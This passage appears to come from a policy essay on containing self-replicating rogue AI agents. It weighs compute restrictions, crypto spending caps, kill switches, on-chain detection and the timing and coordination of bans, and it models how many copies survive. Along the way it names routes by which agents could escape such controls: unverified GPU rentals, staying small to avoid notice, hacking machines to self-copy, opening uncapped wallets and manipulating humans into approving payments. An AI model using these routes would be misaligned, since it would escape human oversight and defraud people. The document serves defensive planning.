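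The other side doubted that access to legitimate compute could be restricted so easily. They argued that large numbers of untracked GPUs were already spread around the world and that many sellers asked buyers for almost no information. Even if the United States and its allies tightened their rules, a few countries with looser ones would be enough to maintain a supply. Another participant reported renting three servers with eight H100s each the week before without any identity check.

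The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Those who doubted that a lockdown would work did not expect rogue agents to get even 5% of the world's GPUs. They thought governments could shut agents out of most of the supply, and that the agents' position would get worse over time. But they argued that somewhat capable agents might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted effort. A defender could accept both views and conclude that controls on compute limit the size of a rogue population without ending it.

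Whether a compute provider would notice a rogue agent also depends on the size of its model. A model with 27 billion parameters needs one H100, while one participant estimated that a ten-terabyte model would need about 20 servers with eight H100s each. At $2 per chip per hour, those 160 chips would cost $7,680 a day, and few providers would overlook an unknown customer who wanted that many.

Small models have improved enough since 2024 to change the argument. In Palisade's tests, a small model copied itself by breaking into other machines, which lets an agent avoid paying rent. Meanwhile, controls on large purchases have become stricter, with new duties for data centers and Nvidia's reported demands for customer lists. As of the end of 2026, the optimists about such controls seem mostly right about large installations but not small ones. A lineage that stayed small enough to escape notice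 would have to use a weaker model.

### Controls that need the agent's cooperation and controls that don't

Researchers have proposed many other controls, and some of them work only on agents whose owners install them.

Marino and Juels call for tests before release. Developers would check whether an agent with access to crypto tends to launch scam contracts, hide its transactions or develop the ability to copy itself. They would also test agents that have no crypto tools, in case those agents can learn to use crypto by themselves. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes testing whether an agent can set itself up on hosting that is hard to shut down, keep running there for a week and make further copies. It also proposes measuring how often agents with different personalities try to do so. An agent can't opt out of a test before its release, though it may behave differently if it notices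 the test. A developer who wants an agent to survive shutdown attempts can skip the tests or use them to pick the agent most likely to survive.

For agents already in use, Marino and Juels suggest kill switches in the contracts that agents create, wallets that need both the agent's and a human's signature, reversible payments, and limits on funding and spending. They want these controls to apply narrowly to agents, since other crypto users would object to them. An agent that holds its own key can open a second wallet or write a new contract without these features. The controls could still help earlier, while the agent has an owner. If the owner's wallet holds $3,000 and releases at most $50 a day, an agent needs 60 days to empty it, and the owner has that long to notice.

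A spending cap or a circuit breaker, which halts payments that look abnormal, is harder to escape if the seller or the stablecoin issuer operates it. Marino and Juels propose that platforms able to freeze funds demand proof of human approval for anomalous transactions, such as a fingerprint or face scan in a mobile app. An agent could not switch off this check, but it might persuade or pay someone to approve a transaction. Marino and Juels call for research on agents that deceive people into rubber-stamping their requests. The check would also delay legitimate payments. If a business's automatic overnight payment were flagged, it would wait until someone was awake to approve it.

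On-chain detection needs no cooperation. Marino and Juels want wallets and exchanges to monitor accounts known to belong to agents, and to search the rest of the ledger for transaction patterns typical of software. This could be cheap, since companies already run fraud detection on the same data. But a lawful trading program may produce similar patterns, and a warning does not stop an agent until an issuer, exchange or supplier acts on it.

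*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds a control for contracts that pay people to commit crimes. Such a contract needs confirmation that the crime took place, which may come from an oracle that uses a language model to read the news. The model could refuse to answer, but it would need to see the contract's code as well as the question, because a question about whether a news story mentions a red balloon looks innocent by itself. The IC3 survey acknowledges that a model would sometimes refuse lawful contracts and miss criminal ones, and that somebody could set up a rival oracle with no safeguards.

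The most aggressive proposal in *Personality Self-Replicators* is to look for security flaws in the software agents run on and use them to shut the agents down. Every copy in a lineage may share a flaw, so this could work on agents that hold wallets and agents that have seized machines. But OpenClaw's developers fix flaws quickly, and defenders who kept a flaw secret to use against rogue agents would leave OpenClaw's ordinary users exposed to criminals.

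### The arithmetic of an incomplete ban

Suppose a lineage starts with one agent and doubles every month (an invented rate). After a year it has 4,096 copies. A ban that removes 99% of them leaves 41, and if those keep doubling, the lineage is back at its old size in less than seven months. A ban that removes 99.99% leaves 0.41 copies on average. If each copy's chance of escape is independent of the others', the chance that none is left is about two in three.

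Timing matters about as much as completeness:

| Months since the first agent | Copies | Average number left by a 99% ban | Chance that a 99% ban leaves none | Chance that a 99.99% ban leaves none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.08 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 64 | 0.64 | 53% | 99.4% |
| 9 | 512 | 5.1 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 41 | Practically zero | 66% |

Banning 99% of copies in the sixth month is nearly as likely to end the lineage as banning 99.99% in the twelfth, and it would be far easier to carry out. To miss only one copy in 10,000, companies would have to act on much weaker evidence and would cut off far more innocent customers.

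The table assumes that a ban can reach every copy. In practice, a ban cannot remove copies whose resources none of the participating companies control. If 5% of the 4,096 copies are out of reach, about 205 survive even a perfect ban on the rest. Making that ban 99.99% effective instead of 99% would reduce the total number of survivors only from 244 to 205. Defenders would then gain more by bringing in another participant, such as a compute marketplace, than by improving their existing detectors.

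Early action also makes it less likely that any copy is out of reach. Suppose each new copy has a 1 in 500 chance of moving to resources that no participant can withdraw. After six months the lineage has made 63 new copies, and the chance that none has moved is 88%. After twelve months it has made 4,095, and the chance that none has moved is about 1 in 3,600. *Personality Self-Replicators* also advises acting early, without giving numbers, on the grounds that defenders may be able to suppress such a population before it has spread far but may find it very difficult or impossible afterward.

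### Whether bans breed the agents they can't reach

In the example with 205 survivors, the copies that defenders couldn't reach were already out of reach before the ban. The ban raised their share of the population from 5% to more than 80% but did not create any of them. It could still increase their number later, through competitive release or because the agents that escaped learn from it.

The second effect is most worrying for a lineage that started with no resistant copies. A ban that removes 99% of the copies leaves 41, all with ordinary accounts. If half of them notice the ban and move their money and hosting elsewhere in response, a lineage that companies could have removed completely now has about 20 copies they can't reach. A ban that caught every copy would leave none to learn from it, although other lineages might still read about it.

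An incomplete ban can probably produce agents that are harder to shut down, and the danger is greatest when the survivors know about the ban and have time to react. That is a reason to prepare properly before acting, but only a weak reason to leave the lineage alone, since in this example 1 copy in 500 was moving out of reach without any ban.

### Acting together or one at a time

Piecemeal bans sometimes leave no more surviving copies than joint ones. Suppose three hosting companies each have a third of the 4,096 copies, and each can find and remove 99% of the copies on its own servers. If all three act on the same day, 41 copies remain, which grow to 164 within two months. If the companies instead act one after another, a month apart, and every new copy rents from the same company as its parent, 164 copies also remain after the third sweep. The delay does not help the agents survive, though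 it gives them more time to do harm.

The result is very different if each new copy picks one of the three companies at random. About 3,140 copies then remain after the third sweep, because the lineage keeps refilling servers that the first two companies have cleared. If each company kept recognizing and refusing new copies after its own sweep, only about 96 would remain. Continuing to refuse new copies can therefore matter as much as having all the companies act on the same day.

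Organizing joint action also takes time, during which the lineage keeps growing. In this example, a month's delay would double the population to 8,192, and a joint 99% ban would then leave 82 copies instead of 41, still far fewer than 3,140. But if a host finds eight copies in the third month, all on its own servers, it should close them at once, because waiting for partners would gain nothing. Waiting makes sense only when a large part of the lineage is elsewhere and someone is able to act there.

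A joint ban has another advantage when it covers different kinds of resources, because an agent can use whatever it keeps to replace what it has lost. If the host, the model provider and the stablecoin issuer all cut the agent off within the same hour, it has no working resource left to help it replace the others.

Wrongly banning a customer from several services at once does much more damage than wrongly suspending a single account. A small company that a detector wrongly flagged would lose its website, software and savings at the same time. Providers taking part in a joint ban would therefore need stronger evidence than any of them requires to suspend a single account, and they would need to offer a quick appeal. Temporary suspensions would be safer than permanent ones in most cases, because a stopped server can be started again.

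Companies would also need a shared way to identify an agent, because a host knows it by its server, a model provider by its API key and an issuer by its wallet address. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to US official Doug Cossa, the government does not yet have a unified system across its own agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity. A register of legitimate agents would not list rogue ones, but it could reduce the number of unknown agents that investigators have to examine.

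### The case for acting anyway

Even a ban that leaves only resistant copies can be worthwhile. Suppose the 205 unreachable copies double every two months instead of every month because they have fewer customers and weaker models. They would need more than eight and a half months to grow back to 4,096. The 41 ordinary survivors of a 99% ban would need less than seven, despite being only a fifth as numerous. If nobody had acted, the original lineage would have reached about 1.6 million copies in the time the resistant copies took to recover, provided it did not run out of customers or machines.

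The surviving agents would also be poorer, because they would have lost their marketplace accounts and reviews, along with any related agents that earned money through them. Fewer and slower agents would send less spam and run fewer scams, and owners of vulnerable computers would have more time to fix them.

Shutting down agents can deprive defenders of information. Agents with ordinary accounts leave records that companies can search, and a host that closes a server as soon as it finds an agent may lose the chance to trace related agents. Watching the agent for a few days could be worthwhile if investigators use the time to find other copies and the agent is not doing serious harm in the meantime.

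Leaving type R agents running for longer would make sense only if they held back type U agents by competing with them. Some oncologists have tried a similar approach, called adaptive therapy, in which they keep drug-sensitive cancer cells alive to hold back the resistant ones. Oncologists can scan the tumor regularly and adjust the dose, but defenders have no comparable way to measure a rogue population. Defenders would also have to let thousands of agents keep defrauding people in the hope of containing a few hundred others.
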